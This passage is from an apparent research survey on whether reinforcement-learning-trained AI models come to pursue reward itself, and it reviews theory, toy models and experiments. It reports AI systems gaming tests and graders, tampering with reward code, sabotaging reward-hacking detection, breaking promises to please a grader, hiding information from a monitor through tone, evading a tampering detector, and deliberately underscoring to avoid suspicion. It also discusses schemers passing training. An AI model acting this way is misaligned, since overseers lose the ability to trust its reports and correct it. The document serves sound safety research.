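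In May 2026, Mallen wrote that reflection and deliberation might even be the dominant cause of AI motivations, and regretted not making this clearer. Mallen still considers the behavioral selection model useful for the short to medium term, mainly because it separates motivations that look alike in training but lead to very different behaviour afterwards. But much of what people want comes from culture, which the selection of their ancestors' behaviour doesn't explain. Mallen expects AI motivations likewise to keep changing during deployment, especially once AIs have better memories and communicate better with one another.

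## When the learned goal is the reward itself

Mallen and Shlegeris rank reward-seeking among the fittest motivations, but training can strengthen a motivation only if it already affects what the model does. Alex Turner built his much-discussed 2022 essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, around this point, arguing that agents trained by reinforcement learning probably won't care mainly about reward. At the time, the dispute rested almost entirely on thought experiments. There is now evidence from language models, but it is mixed.

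### Turner's argument

In Turner's main example, an AI puts trash in a bin while a person watches and presses a button each time it succeeds. Each press updates the AI's network, strengthening the computations that were active at the time, which recognised the trash and moved the arm. The AI may later work out what the button does and consider pressing it. Doing so would make it more likely to press the button again, but its past updates have given it no reason to want that.

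An agent can still come to value reward if it is already thinking about reward when it earns some. Turner compares this to someone who eats pizza while thinking about how rewarding the pizza will be. The pleasure then strengthens that thought, along with more ordinary thoughts about pizza. Turner counts an agent as a reward optimiser only if it reliably prefers getting reward to completing the task when it can have only one of them.

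The essay also argues that an agent may never tamper with its reward during training, in which case training cannot reinforce tampering. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm will find the policy with the most reward, but they assume that it tries every action in every state. Such an algorithm would eventually be drawn to a very rewarding drug on the far side of the world, as value spread back along the corridor in the earlier example. But a real agent that tried everything would soon destroy itself. An agent that foresees how tampering would change its values may also avoid it deliberately, much as people avoid addictive drugs.

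Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly, such as policy gradients. Turner also accepts that people, who probably learn partly by reinforcement, often care somewhat about pleasure for its own sake.

### Replies to the argument

Critics replied that ordinary grading errors, like the faulty test in the earlier example, are enough to make training favour reward over the task, even if the agent never experiences tampering. Limited exploration therefore protects the intended goal only if the reward matches the task almost perfectly in the situations the agent meets. This argument is strong for language models, whose graders make many mistakes, but weaker for the maze agents, whose reward was correct.

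Another reply is that a simple training algorithm can produce a network that pursues reward in a sophisticated way. A contribution to the discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target?* considers an agent trained by policy gradients that learned to change its choice after five failures. Five failures may be just enough evidence to overcome a low prior probability that the environment has changed. For example, suppose a good lever fails half the time, a bad one always fails, and there is a 4% chance that the agent's lever has gone bad. Each failure doubles the odds that it has, so the probability is 40% after four failures and 57% after five. The network would then contain something equivalent to a model of the environment and a plan for maximising reward, though the training algorithm has neither.

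This example shows that Turner's point about training algorithms doesn't automatically apply to the agents they produce. But the agent has to observe whether it succeeded. Most of the maze agents had no such information, and Shah and colleagues' sphere-following agent could see its reward but ignored it.

One participant in the debate argued that a longer causal path gives proxies more time to become entrenched. On this view, an agent that starts out knowing nothing will first learn about nearby nodes and how to control them. If controlling an intermediate node already earns 90% of the possible reward, switching to reward itself would gain little, and the established behaviour may be hard to displace. Language models, however, already know about graders from pretraining, so they may not have to discover the later nodes at all.

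### A toy model of how reward-seeking spreads

*Physics of RL*, from March 2026, asks when training should favour reasoning about reward over behaviour that earns reward without such reasoning. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about reward and those that do not. The expected reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward. The "reward-seeking skill" a is its average reward when it does, and the "local skill" b is its average reward when it does not. The difference a − b is the skill gap.

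Each quantity is a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that keeps it between 0 and 1, of an underlying parameter. If training moves those parameters in the direction that raises expected reward, the rates of change are

dp/dt = α_p p²(1 − p)² (a − b)

da/dt = α_a p a²(1 − a)²

db/dt = α_b (1 − p) b²(1 − b)²

The constants α, called "learnabilities", set how quickly each quantity can change. In the first equation, reward-seeking becomes more common only while it earns more than the alternative. In the other two, each skill improves in proportion to how often the model uses it. In a single environment, reward-seeking can therefore win if it starts with an advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if it starts without one but improves very quickly.

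When an agent trains on many environments, learnability also depends on transfer, which is how much an improvement in one environment carries over to the others. If n environments are identical and a fraction c of each improvement carries over, the effective learnability is 1 + (n − 1)c times its value with a single environment. Reward-seeking reasoning, reward-seeking skill and local skill can each have a different c.

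A simple case can be solved exactly. Suppose reward-seeking always earns 0.8, local skill starts at 0.2, and α_p and α_b are both 1. The model initially reasons about reward in 1% of attempts. Its tendency to do so transfers fully between environments, but local skill doesn't transfer at all. Dividing the first equation by the third removes time. By the point at which local skill has risen to 0.8 and the skill gap has closed, the quantity

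ln(p / (1 − p)) − 1/p

has increased by 3.91n from its starting value of −104.6. Solving for p gives the following results.

| Number of environments | Probability of reward-seeking when the skill gap closes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 4.3% |
| 25 | 19% |
| 26 | 41% |
| 27 | 90% |
| 30 | Over 99.99% |

With few environments, the model learns to do each task well before reward-seeking spreads. With more than about 26, reward-seeking spreads first, and the task-specific skills then improve very slowly because the model hardly uses them. *Physics of RL* calls this threshold the critical diversity. It is roughly inversely proportional to how often the model reasons about reward at the start of training. If that share is 0.1% of attempts instead of 1%, the threshold rises to about 257 environments.

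The essay found similar lines in simulations with up to 10,000 environments that varied in how alike they were and how easy they were to learn. It rescaled each simulation to make the results comparable, so only the slopes of the lines are informative, not the absolute numbers of environments.

The prediction depends heavily on transfer. If local skill also transferred fully in the case above, the number of environments, n, would cancel out, and reward-seeking would still be at 1.0% when the gap closed. Many useful skills do transfer. A reader of the essay gave the example of arithmetic, which applies to many tasks and involves no reasoning about reward. The reader also suggested adding a penalty for skills to the model. This could favour reward-seeking if one general skill replaced many local ones, or count against it if reward-seeking worked only on top of local skills.

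Other assumptions in the model are doubtful. It treats reward-seeking as a single quantity that is either present or absent in each attempt, and adds transfer from different environments linearly. It also assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help a reward-seeker do that task, an assumption the essay calls probably unrealistic. To test these assumptions, the essay proposes giving small language models known skill gaps, training them on different numbers of environments, and measuring how far each skill transfers.

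The equations do not contain a causal graph, so the number of nodes between action and reward cannot affect the result directly. A longer path might still make reward harder to recognise, which would lower the starting probability of reward-seeking, or it might reduce how well local skills transfer. Both possibilities would have to be tested empirically.

### When two motives earn the same reward

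Reward-seeking and the intended motive often earn the same reward, in which case the skill gap is zero. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) studies this situation using three patterns of thought that compete inside a model. One usually fails at the task. The other two, one aligned and one misaligned, both succeed in training, but the misaligned one behaves badly in new situations.

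In this model, the update to a pattern's parameter is proportional to the pattern's current probability times its advantage. The two successful patterns have the same advantage, so whichever is more common grows faster. Suppose the aligned pattern starts at 6% and the misaligned one at 4%, both always succeed, and the other 90% of attempts always fail. By the time the failure rate has dropped to 1%, the aligned pattern has reached about 91.5% and the misaligned one only 7.5%. Swapping the starting probabilities would reverse this outcome, but the average reward would be the same throughout training.

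Geodesic also considers a model that can earn an average reward of 0.8 by attempting tasks faithfully, or a reward of 1 by cheating. If cheating starts out rare enough, the model first learns to do the tasks faithfully, then switches to cheating with enough further training. When the updates use small random samples of attempts, a few chance instances of cheating early on can establish it sooner.

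These results give some support to both sides of the debate about Turner's essay. Limited exploration can keep a model away from a more rewarding strategy for a long time, but this protection weakens if the model occasionally tries that strategy and training continues. Geodesic presents the results as aids to intuition and does not claim that they describe language models.

### Reward hacking and tampering in language models

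Language models often earn reward in ways their designers did not intend, which is known as reward hacking. Redwood Research's examples include writing the expected answers to tests directly into a program and training on the test data. This seems to be evidence that the models want reward.

Turner disagrees in a follow-up essay, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*. Turner points out that "reward hacking" has covered two kinds of behaviour since 2016. In specification gaming, a model exploits a flaw in how the designers defined success. In reward optimisation, a model chooses actions because they maximise reward, and might tamper with the reward process or search for whatever output its reward model scores highest. Turner argues that nearly all the observed cases are specification gaming. For instance, a model that rewrites a failing test might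 only be trying to make the tests pass, which is upstream of reward.

A reply to the follow-up accepts that o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, probably wouldn't short-circuit its own reward if it could. But it argues that o3's goal is to solve "the task" in a sense closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, because interfering with test code can count as solving it. If later models pursue this goal whatever the consequences, the reply predicts dangers similar to those of a pure reward optimiser. On this view, a goal's exact place in the causal chain matters less to safety once it is downstream of what the designers wanted.

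In an older experiment, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested directly whether a language model would tamper with its reward. They first trained it on a series of tasks that it could exploit in increasingly serious ways, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. They then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. It rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, or about one in 700, while a model trained only to be helpful never did so in 100,000. Training on the earlier tasks therefore made the model somewhat more likely to tamper with its reward. As Turner's follow-up notes, the experiment tested only tampering, and a model can pursue reward without tampering.

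In Anthropic's 2025 study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught a model about possible hacks through additional documents, then trained it in coding environments from the company's actual training where those hacks worked. The model learned to use the hacks and also began to misbehave in other settings. When asked to work on code for a project on detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time. A June 2026 study that used reinforcement learning alone found reward hacking without egregious misalignment. Neither result establishes that a model has learned reward as its goal, since even sabotaging a detection tool brings no reward in the current episode unless a grader happens to reward it.

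### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The clearest way to distinguish a reward-seeker from a model with the intended goal is to change what the model believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, uses this method.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers that described the grader's preferences as fact. Telling the models about the grader in a prompt would not work well, because capable models often recognise such a statement as a test. The documents never showed an AI acting on the grader's preferences, since the models might have copied the behaviour.

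A change in one belief is hard to interpret by itself. If a model learns that its grader prefers double quotation marks and starts to use them, it may have inferred that users prefer them too. Early experiments had this problem. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want to comply. Højmark and colleagues therefore gave the grader and another authority opposite preferences, and trained a second copy of the model with the preferences reversed. If R₁ is how often a feature appears when the grader favours it and the other authority opposes it, and R₂ is how often it appears in the reverse case, the measured gap is

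ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other evaluations, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training and to the original model's lean towards the grader. Differences between the invented documents could also favour one authority, so changes in the gap between versions of a model are more informative than the gap for any one version.

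They then tested four checkpoints that OpenAI had saved at different stages of o3's reinforcement learning. For each checkpoint, they trained 36 copies on different sets of documents and measured coding style in 14 evaluations. The average gap in favour of the grader grew over reinforcement learning, whether the opposing authority was the users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented European law. Gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little. If later checkpoints had simply believed the documents more readily, those gaps should have grown as well. The trend was clear on short Python problems and in a task about keeping promises, but mixed on two other coding evaluations.

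The promise task also tested honesty. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, which it needs to complete its work. Some copies learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and others learned the reverse.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
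|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

On the scale of the formula above, the gap rises from about 0.75 to 4.2. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate even before it read any documents. This suggests that it assumed by default that task completion was what counted, and that learning otherwise changed its behaviour. Both sets of documents lowered the early checkpoint's rate well below its starting level, perhaps because they all drew attention to honesty.

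Højmark and colleagues also measured two models that Redwood Research had trained to hack coding tests by editing the test files. For one choice of coding style, the average difference in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents did not mention editing test files, so training on one kind of hack seems to have made the models more responsive to the grader in general.

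### Which node the late checkpoint pursues

The relevant part of the causal path is

work done → grader's judgement → reward recorded → policy updated

The documents changed the model's beliefs about the first link. A model that valued task completion for its own sake should have broken the promise in both conditions, and one that valued honesty should have kept it in both. A model that put its developers first should have done the opposite of the late checkpoint. So, at least in these tasks, the late checkpoint's behaviour depends strongly on the grader's judgement or something downstream of it.

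The experiment cannot show which of those nodes the model pursues, because the documents did not break the links between them. It also cannot show whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake. As Højmark and colleagues acknowledge, a model that wanted approval only to protect some other goal from retraining would pass and fail the same tests. The model may instead treat the grader as the authority on what the task is, without valuing approval or reward in themselves. This would fit the idea that models pursue "the task" in a sense close to reward.

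Even so, the results count against a broad reading of Turner's argument. Turner allowed that an agent could come to value reward if it was already thinking about reward, and language models do think about it. On evaluations designed to elicit such reasoning, the two o3 checkpoints discussed their graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In one selected example, a user asked for an odd number, but the surrounding data indicated that the grader rewarded even numbers, and the late checkpoint answered 4.

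Some of this reasoning may also happen without appearing in the text a model writes. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to exploit from those that are harder. Anthropic also found that suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

The o3 results come from a single training run, and the checkpoints had not received the safety training that OpenAI gives its released models. The tasks were mostly short. Training on invented documents may also change more than the intended belief, and the researchers did not compare the models broadly before and after that training. A model that recognised the documents as false might hide its preferences, which could make the method less reliable as models improve.

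### Goals close to reward that predict different behaviour

The various fitness-seeking goals lead to different behaviour once training no longer links them. The difference depends partly on what counts as an episode, which Redwood Research defines as the set of actions that share a reward. An episode may be shorter or longer than a conversation. If developers separately reward a model for confessing to its reward hacks, the confession is a new episode, so a model that cares only about reward on the current episode would have a reason to confess.

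The same reasoning applies when one copy of a model monitors another. A monitor that seeks reward on its own episode has little reason to cover for the other copy, because it earns reward by reporting misconduct. This incentive weakens if the misconduct is too subtle for developers to recognise, since a report might then earn nothing. An influence-seeker might stay silent even about much more obvious misconduct, because a report could lead the developers to withdraw the model.

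Details of the training algorithm can create further goals. Some methods compare several attempts at the same task and strengthen those that score above the group's average. If eight attempts all score 0.5, none has an advantage over the average. If one attempt reduced the other seven scores to 0 while keeping its own 0.5, the average would drop to about 0.06 and its advantage would rise to about 0.44. Such a method could favour a model whose goal is to outscore parallel attempts, and that model would be less likely to cooperate with them. Many algorithms also limit how much one update can change an action's probability. Beyond that limit, additional reward has no effect on selection, so a model that took large risks for extremely high rewards would be slightly less fit than one that pursued influence directly.

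Models also differ in how they act when they believe they are outside training. Some fitness-seekers might always act on the possibility that they are in training, however unlikely it seems. Others might give reward less weight as training seems less likely, so that their other motives, which could be good or bad, matter more. The promise experiment doesn't distinguish between these cases, so we can't use it to predict how often a similar model would break promises once nobody was grading it.

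Behaviour outside controlled experiments is often consistent with more than one of these goals. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, which Højmark and colleagues discuss, the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted an imperfect solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. An influence-seeker would give up some score to avoid notice, but so would a reward-seeker that expected someone to check the result and lower its reward.

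Højmark and colleagues describe a similarly ambiguous case from June 2026. When METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, the model built exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's hidden tests. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software.

This behaviour is aimed at the grader's judgement, but several goals could explain it. A model might want to know what the hidden tests contain because it values a high score, because it hopes a high score will bring it influence, or because it takes its task to be passing the tests. Evaluation scores also don't normally update a model's parameters, so an agent that pursues them is pursuing something that resembles reward, or that accompanied reward in training. It may also wrongly believe it is still in training.

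Some models now seem to consider nodes further downstream. In October 2026, Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, about a Chinese language model. A model must consider the effects of an update to seek influence through training, but it can consider them without trying to control them.

A variation on the contrastive method could separate some of these goals. The documents would vary what happens to the grader's scores rather than what the grader rewards. One copy of a model would learn that scores on a certain kind of task update its parameters, and another would learn that the developers record those scores and then discard them. A model whose goal is the score itself should try equally hard to score well in both cases, while one whose goal is influence should try less hard when the scores have no effect. The documents would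 also have to make clear that the developers don't use the discarded scores to decide which model to release, since a model seeking influence would otherwise still have a reason to score well.

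## Changing the causal path to change what is learned

If a model pursues its grader's judgement, designers can change how that judgement depends on the model's actions. They can cut a link in the causal path, or shorten the path so that the reward arrives before the model can interfere with it. Researchers can prove whether such a change leaves an ideal reward-maximiser with nothing to gain from tampering. They need experiments to find out whether it also changes the goal that a real network learns, and there are far fewer of these experiments than proofs.

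### Cutting the paths that make tampering pay

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues have the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds judge every predicted future state by its current reward function, so it gains nothing by changing that function. As an earlier section explained, such an agent may still protect the function from correction. In a variant that removes this incentive too, the agent plans as if its current function will guide all its later actions, although this may be false. This agent neither avoids the user nor steps on the parameter tiles, and it gathers diamonds as intended. However, because it doesn't plan for corrections, it may push rocks into the goal area and have to remove them after a correction. It also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

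Another design scores the agent by the reward function that the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. This agent can plan for corrections, but it may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

Fake diamonds on the camera lens require a different change to the causal path, because they alter the reward function's input. Here the reward can depend on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. An agent that has learned to predict its future observations needs to keep track of the real diamonds, since the fake ones can come off the lens. But the agent's beliefs are hard to read. A network might encode 90% confidence in one state as (0.9, 0.1), and after further training as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that didn't account for the change would reward the opposite behaviour.

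Everitt, Hutter and colleagues support these designs with causal diagrams, not experiments. The designs apply most directly to agents that plan with an explicit objective. Cutting a link may not change what a network learns from recorded rewards. If the network never tampers in training, it receives the same rewards with or without the link, so a network that would learn to gather keys with the link would also learn to gather them without it.

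### Rating an action the agent did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested a similar cut in the causal path on neural networks. In their method, a supervisor rates each action by its expected long-term consequences, and the agent maximises the current rating without regard to later ones. If the supervisor rated the action the agent had just taken, tampering could inflate its own rating. Under decoupled approval, the agent therefore draws two actions independently from its policy. It performs one and is trained only on the supervisor's rating of the other.

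Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever rating the agent receives. An agent that asks about its own actions sees 1 for working and 10 for tampering. If a decoupled agent tampers half the time, its questions about working return 1 + 5 = 6 on average, and its questions about tampering return 0 + 5 = 5. Working stays ahead by 1 however often the agent tampers. In general, if k is the action the agent asks about and c is the amount that tampering adds,

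E[ (rating of k + c) ∇ log π(k) ] = E[ (rating of k) ∇ log π(k) ]

because c is independent of k and ∇ log π(k) averages zero. The proof assumes that tampering raises the ratings of all actions equally. It fails for an action that raises only its own rating.

The main experiment used a 3D game where the distance between two blocks stores the agent's feedback, so moving a block changes the feedback. The agent's task is to collect small apples worth 1 each, then stand on a sensor that opens the way to a large apple worth 10. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

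| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary, with feedback the agent cannot change | 6% | 14.8 |

The clearest comparison is between the tampering rates of 18% and 6%, since those two agents differ only in which action the supervisor rates. With Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The larger drop from 78% is harder to interpret because the approval agents both stopped looking ahead and learned from ratings based on the true rewards. Without decoupling, the approval agents tampered when a block lay near their route but did not go looking for one.

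The penalty failed because the agent learned to evade the detector, which had caught every episode of tampering by an earlier agent. The new agent moved the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

Agents that walk past the blocks are evidently not pursuing the stored number, so decoupling seems to have affected the learned goal as well as the incentive. The experiment doesn't show whether those agents pursue apples or a correlate of apples, because the researchers tested the agents only on their training tasks. Decoupling also makes the supervisor's job harder, because the supervisor must accurately rate actions that never happened.

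### Ignoring effects through part of the world

Both freezing the reward function and decoupling approval are special cases of a broader method, which Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, set out. Designers first identify a "delicate" part of the world, one that is easy to manipulate and hard to write a reward for, such as a user's political beliefs. Call it Z. The agent then chooses the action that maximises

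E[ U(Z ← d₀) ]

where d₀ is a default action. This is the utility the agent would get if Z developed as it would under the default, while everything else responded to the agent's actual choice.

In their example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person blocks the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

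An alternative is to penalise the agent for affecting the delicate part at all. In the essay series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that such a penalty gives a recommender system a reason to stop users from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to change their interests or to preserve them.

Path-specific objectives can still have side effects. In Farquhar, Carey and Everitt's simulation of a recommender system with ten types of user and ten types of article, these objectives slowed the drift in users' preferences without much loss of accuracy. But preferences drifted even when recommendations were random, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. The method is therefore safe only if the delicate part tends to be all right when nobody is trying to influence it. It also needs a causal model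 good enough to predict what would have happened under the default, and experiments alone generally cannot provide such a model over more than one step.

### Rewarding steps as they are taken

Another approach is to shorten the main path to reward. Outcome-based training rewards finished work, while process-based supervision rewards each step as the agent takes it, based on how good the step seems. For example, a supervisor might reward the agent for taking a useful key, without waiting for a chest to open.

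Step-by-step rewards do not shorten the path by themselves, because most algorithms also credit each step with the rewards that follow it. An early step that helps the agent fool a later grader can still pay. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, remove that later credit. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary training favours the action with the highest expected return, while MONA favours the action that maximises

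while MONA favours the action that maximises

rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be, made without observing the step's results. The agent can still learn long plans, but the foresight has to come from the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues apply the graphical condition for control incentives to this objective. An agent that maximises it may have reason to control the immediate result of its action and the immediate reward and approval, but not any later state or reward. The agent may still benefit from misleading the overseer about the current step.

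They tested MONA in three environments. In one, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The grader checked that the tests were valid and correct, but not that they covered the problem. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model repeated one trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only a list that was already in order and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, MONA models earned less training reward but did better on thorough tests they had not seen.

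Another environment gave the same language model an incentive to hide information from a monitor. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded answer, while comparing income with expenses predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer earned a reward of 1 and a wrong one earned −1, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

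The model given ordinary training exceeded that limit, although the monitor found almost no mention of nationality. The model had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. Its score fell sharply when the researchers swapped the nationalities. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

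The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. The ordinarily trained model still hid it. The researchers suspect that the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before this training. If so, this is another case of earlier habits determining which strategy a model finds.

### How far ahead the agent looks

The third environment is a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, and the episode ends when the camera sees this happen. By first blocking the camera with a box, the agent can get both boxes into the hole and earn 2, less a small cost for each step:

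camera blocked → first box unseen → episode continues → second box rewarded

MONA agents pushed in one box, as intended, while agents that optimised over a longer horizon learned to block the camera. Training a neural network in the ordinary way also led to camera-blocking, but MONA training did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced this difference.

Farquhar and colleagues came close to the missing experiment on causal distance when they raised the number of boxes needed to block the camera from one to two or three. The more boxes were needed, the further ahead an agent could look and still behave as intended. But extra boxes also lengthened the delay, so the experiment did not isolate the number of causal steps. The agents in this variation computed their plans by repeated value updates, so the result concerns what an optimiser with a limited horizon will do, not which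 goal a network learns.

A second variation tested whether MONA prevents camera-blocking only because its agents seldom try it. The researchers started with a neural network that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed this behaviour in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. MONA evidently changes which behaviour training reinforces, as well as which behaviour agents explore. But the test took place in the training environment, so the network might have learned to value having one box in the hole, to value high approval, or only to follow a routine.

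MONA's benefit depends on keeping outcomes out of the approval. In a version of the loan task, the researchers based approval on a separate, frozen model's decision after reading the summary. The trained model again began to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the frozen model's decision. If approval depended fully on real outcomes, MONA would turn back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

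Training with MONA also means losing strategies that are good for reasons the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues mention "Move 37", a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked like a blunder to experts and turned out to be brilliant. They don't recommend MONA for current systems because they think monitoring should be tried first.

### Less tampering, but a nearer proxy

A shorter causal path makes the reward depend more on what looks like progress at each step. Suppose an overseer in keys and chests gives 0.8 for taking any key and 1 for opening a chest. In a maze full of chests, 0.8 may be a fair estimate of a key's value. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the same overseer would reinforce taking seven useless keys, while a reward only for opening chests would give nothing for them.

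The same change removes the agent's reason to tamper with the record of opened chests, if approval does not depend on that record. The agent could therefore become less likely to tamper but more likely to collect keys. An overseer who noticed that no chests remained could prevent the extra collecting by not rewarding surplus keys. Nobody has tested this prediction with MONA, but the Pacman agent that learned to survive instead of finishing its food shows how rewarding an intermediate step can go wrong.

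The programming task shows that the outcome can depend heavily on the model's starting habits. The reward for writing tests did not favour thorough tests over ten easy ones. MONA removed the pressure to write trivial tests, and its models still wrote varied ones, presumably because of their earlier training. A model that started with worse habits might not have written varied tests.

The model can also take some shortcuts within a single step. When writing its code, it could list the expected answers to its own tests instead of solving the problem, and MONA would not prevent this. Smaller steps would be easier to check, but they would leave more of the planning to the overseer. Letting the model explain its steps gives the overseer more information, but it also makes it easier for the model to win approval by persuasion.

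### Why a schemer could still pass

MONA's incentive result assumes that the agent values only the current reward and approval. A schemer has reason to satisfy whatever standard determines its selection, and under MONA that standard includes approval. MONA can penalise a schemer that takes steps the overseer dislikes, but a schemer that waits for deployment need not take any such steps during training.

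The experiment in which MONA removed camera-blocking does not answer this objection, because that policy misbehaved in training and so gave the algorithm something to penalise. A model that was scheming patiently would take the same approved steps as a model with the intended goal, and would receive the same updates. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive but does not guarantee good behaviour, and that a model with a "character" from elsewhere in its training might pursue hacks that MONA does not encourage. Training on short steps may also make long-range planning less likely to develop, though language models already learn a good deal about planning from text.

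### Asking for the behaviour that training rewards

Every method so far changes how reward depends on behaviour. Developers can instead leave the reward alone and change the instructions. If a flawed test rewards special-casing, they can tell the model during training to special-case the test, then drop that instruction in deployment. This technique, called inoculation prompting, is meant to change what the model learns. A model that follows instructions no longer loses reward for doing so, which makes training less likely to replace that motivation with another. An ideal reward-maximiser's incentives stay the same, since the hack earns as much as before.

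Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate example answers and receives no reward. In one test, every example program gave the right answer for a visible test case and failed on others. Models trained with an instruction requesting such programs later hacked less and wrote more correct code than models trained without it. With two of the four instructions, the model was better at coding after training than before, presumably because it still learned correct syntax from the faulty programs.

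The technique also worked when a feature of the training data correlated with the right answer. The researchers selected restaurant reviews so that those mentioning ambiance always had high ratings, then reversed the pattern in the test. With the best wording, telling the model during training to rate such reviews higher recovered most of the lost accuracy. Wording also mattered in a maths task meant to reduce flattery, where changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if…" made the instruction much less effective.

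One explanation is that a model needs to change less when the instruction already makes the answer likely. In a choice between two answers, an example pushes the model towards the answer shown in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the model's current probability of giving that answer. Suppose the model would hack 1% of the time unasked and 90% when asked. The push is then proportional to 0.99 without the instruction and 0.10 with it. In most of the tests by Wichers and colleagues, instructions that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training did tend to work better. This can't be the whole explanation, because none of the coding instructions made their base model hack before training, yet those instructions still helped.

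Reinforcement learning has given similar results. In a 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model that hacks were acceptable. This reduced the resulting misalignment by 75–90%, although the model still learned to hack more than 99% of the time. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two models could pass arithmetic problems by exploiting a loophole in the tests. They used the loophole nearly every time with an added training instruction, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the instruction for testing.

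Removing the instruction creates a distinguishing situation, so these tests provide more direct evidence about learned behaviour than a proof about incentives can. They don't establish whether the model learned to follow instructions or only to hack when it sees a certain phrase. Maxime Riché and nielsrolf argue in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* (2026) that part of the apparent benefit comes from models tying behaviour to consistent features of their training prompts. This probably doesn't explain the whole benefit, because Wichers and colleagues found that unrelated instructions worked much less well.

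The learned behaviour can also return. Another paper called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), by Tan and colleagues, trained models on insecure code while telling them that they were malicious. The models behaved well under ordinary prompts, but the prompt "You are evil" easily brought out broader misbehaviour. Even telling a model that it wrote secure code brought back some of this misbehaviour. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide such misbehaviour until something in the context triggers it.

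Developers also have to know which bad behaviour to request, which Anthropic lists as a limitation of the work by Wichers and colleagues. Anthropic adds that the technique sometimes made models more willing to follow harmful instructions. Rewarding models for obeying bad requests could plausibly have this effect.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries a related approach, using labels that describe how the model's work will be evaluated. The aim is for the model to learn from weak evaluation how to behave under stronger evaluation. Its two experiments are small proofs of concept. Such labels might also lead a model to pay closer attention to its grader, strengthening the tendency that grew during o3's training. Changing the model's beliefs about its grader, as in the promise-keeping test, could show whether this happens.
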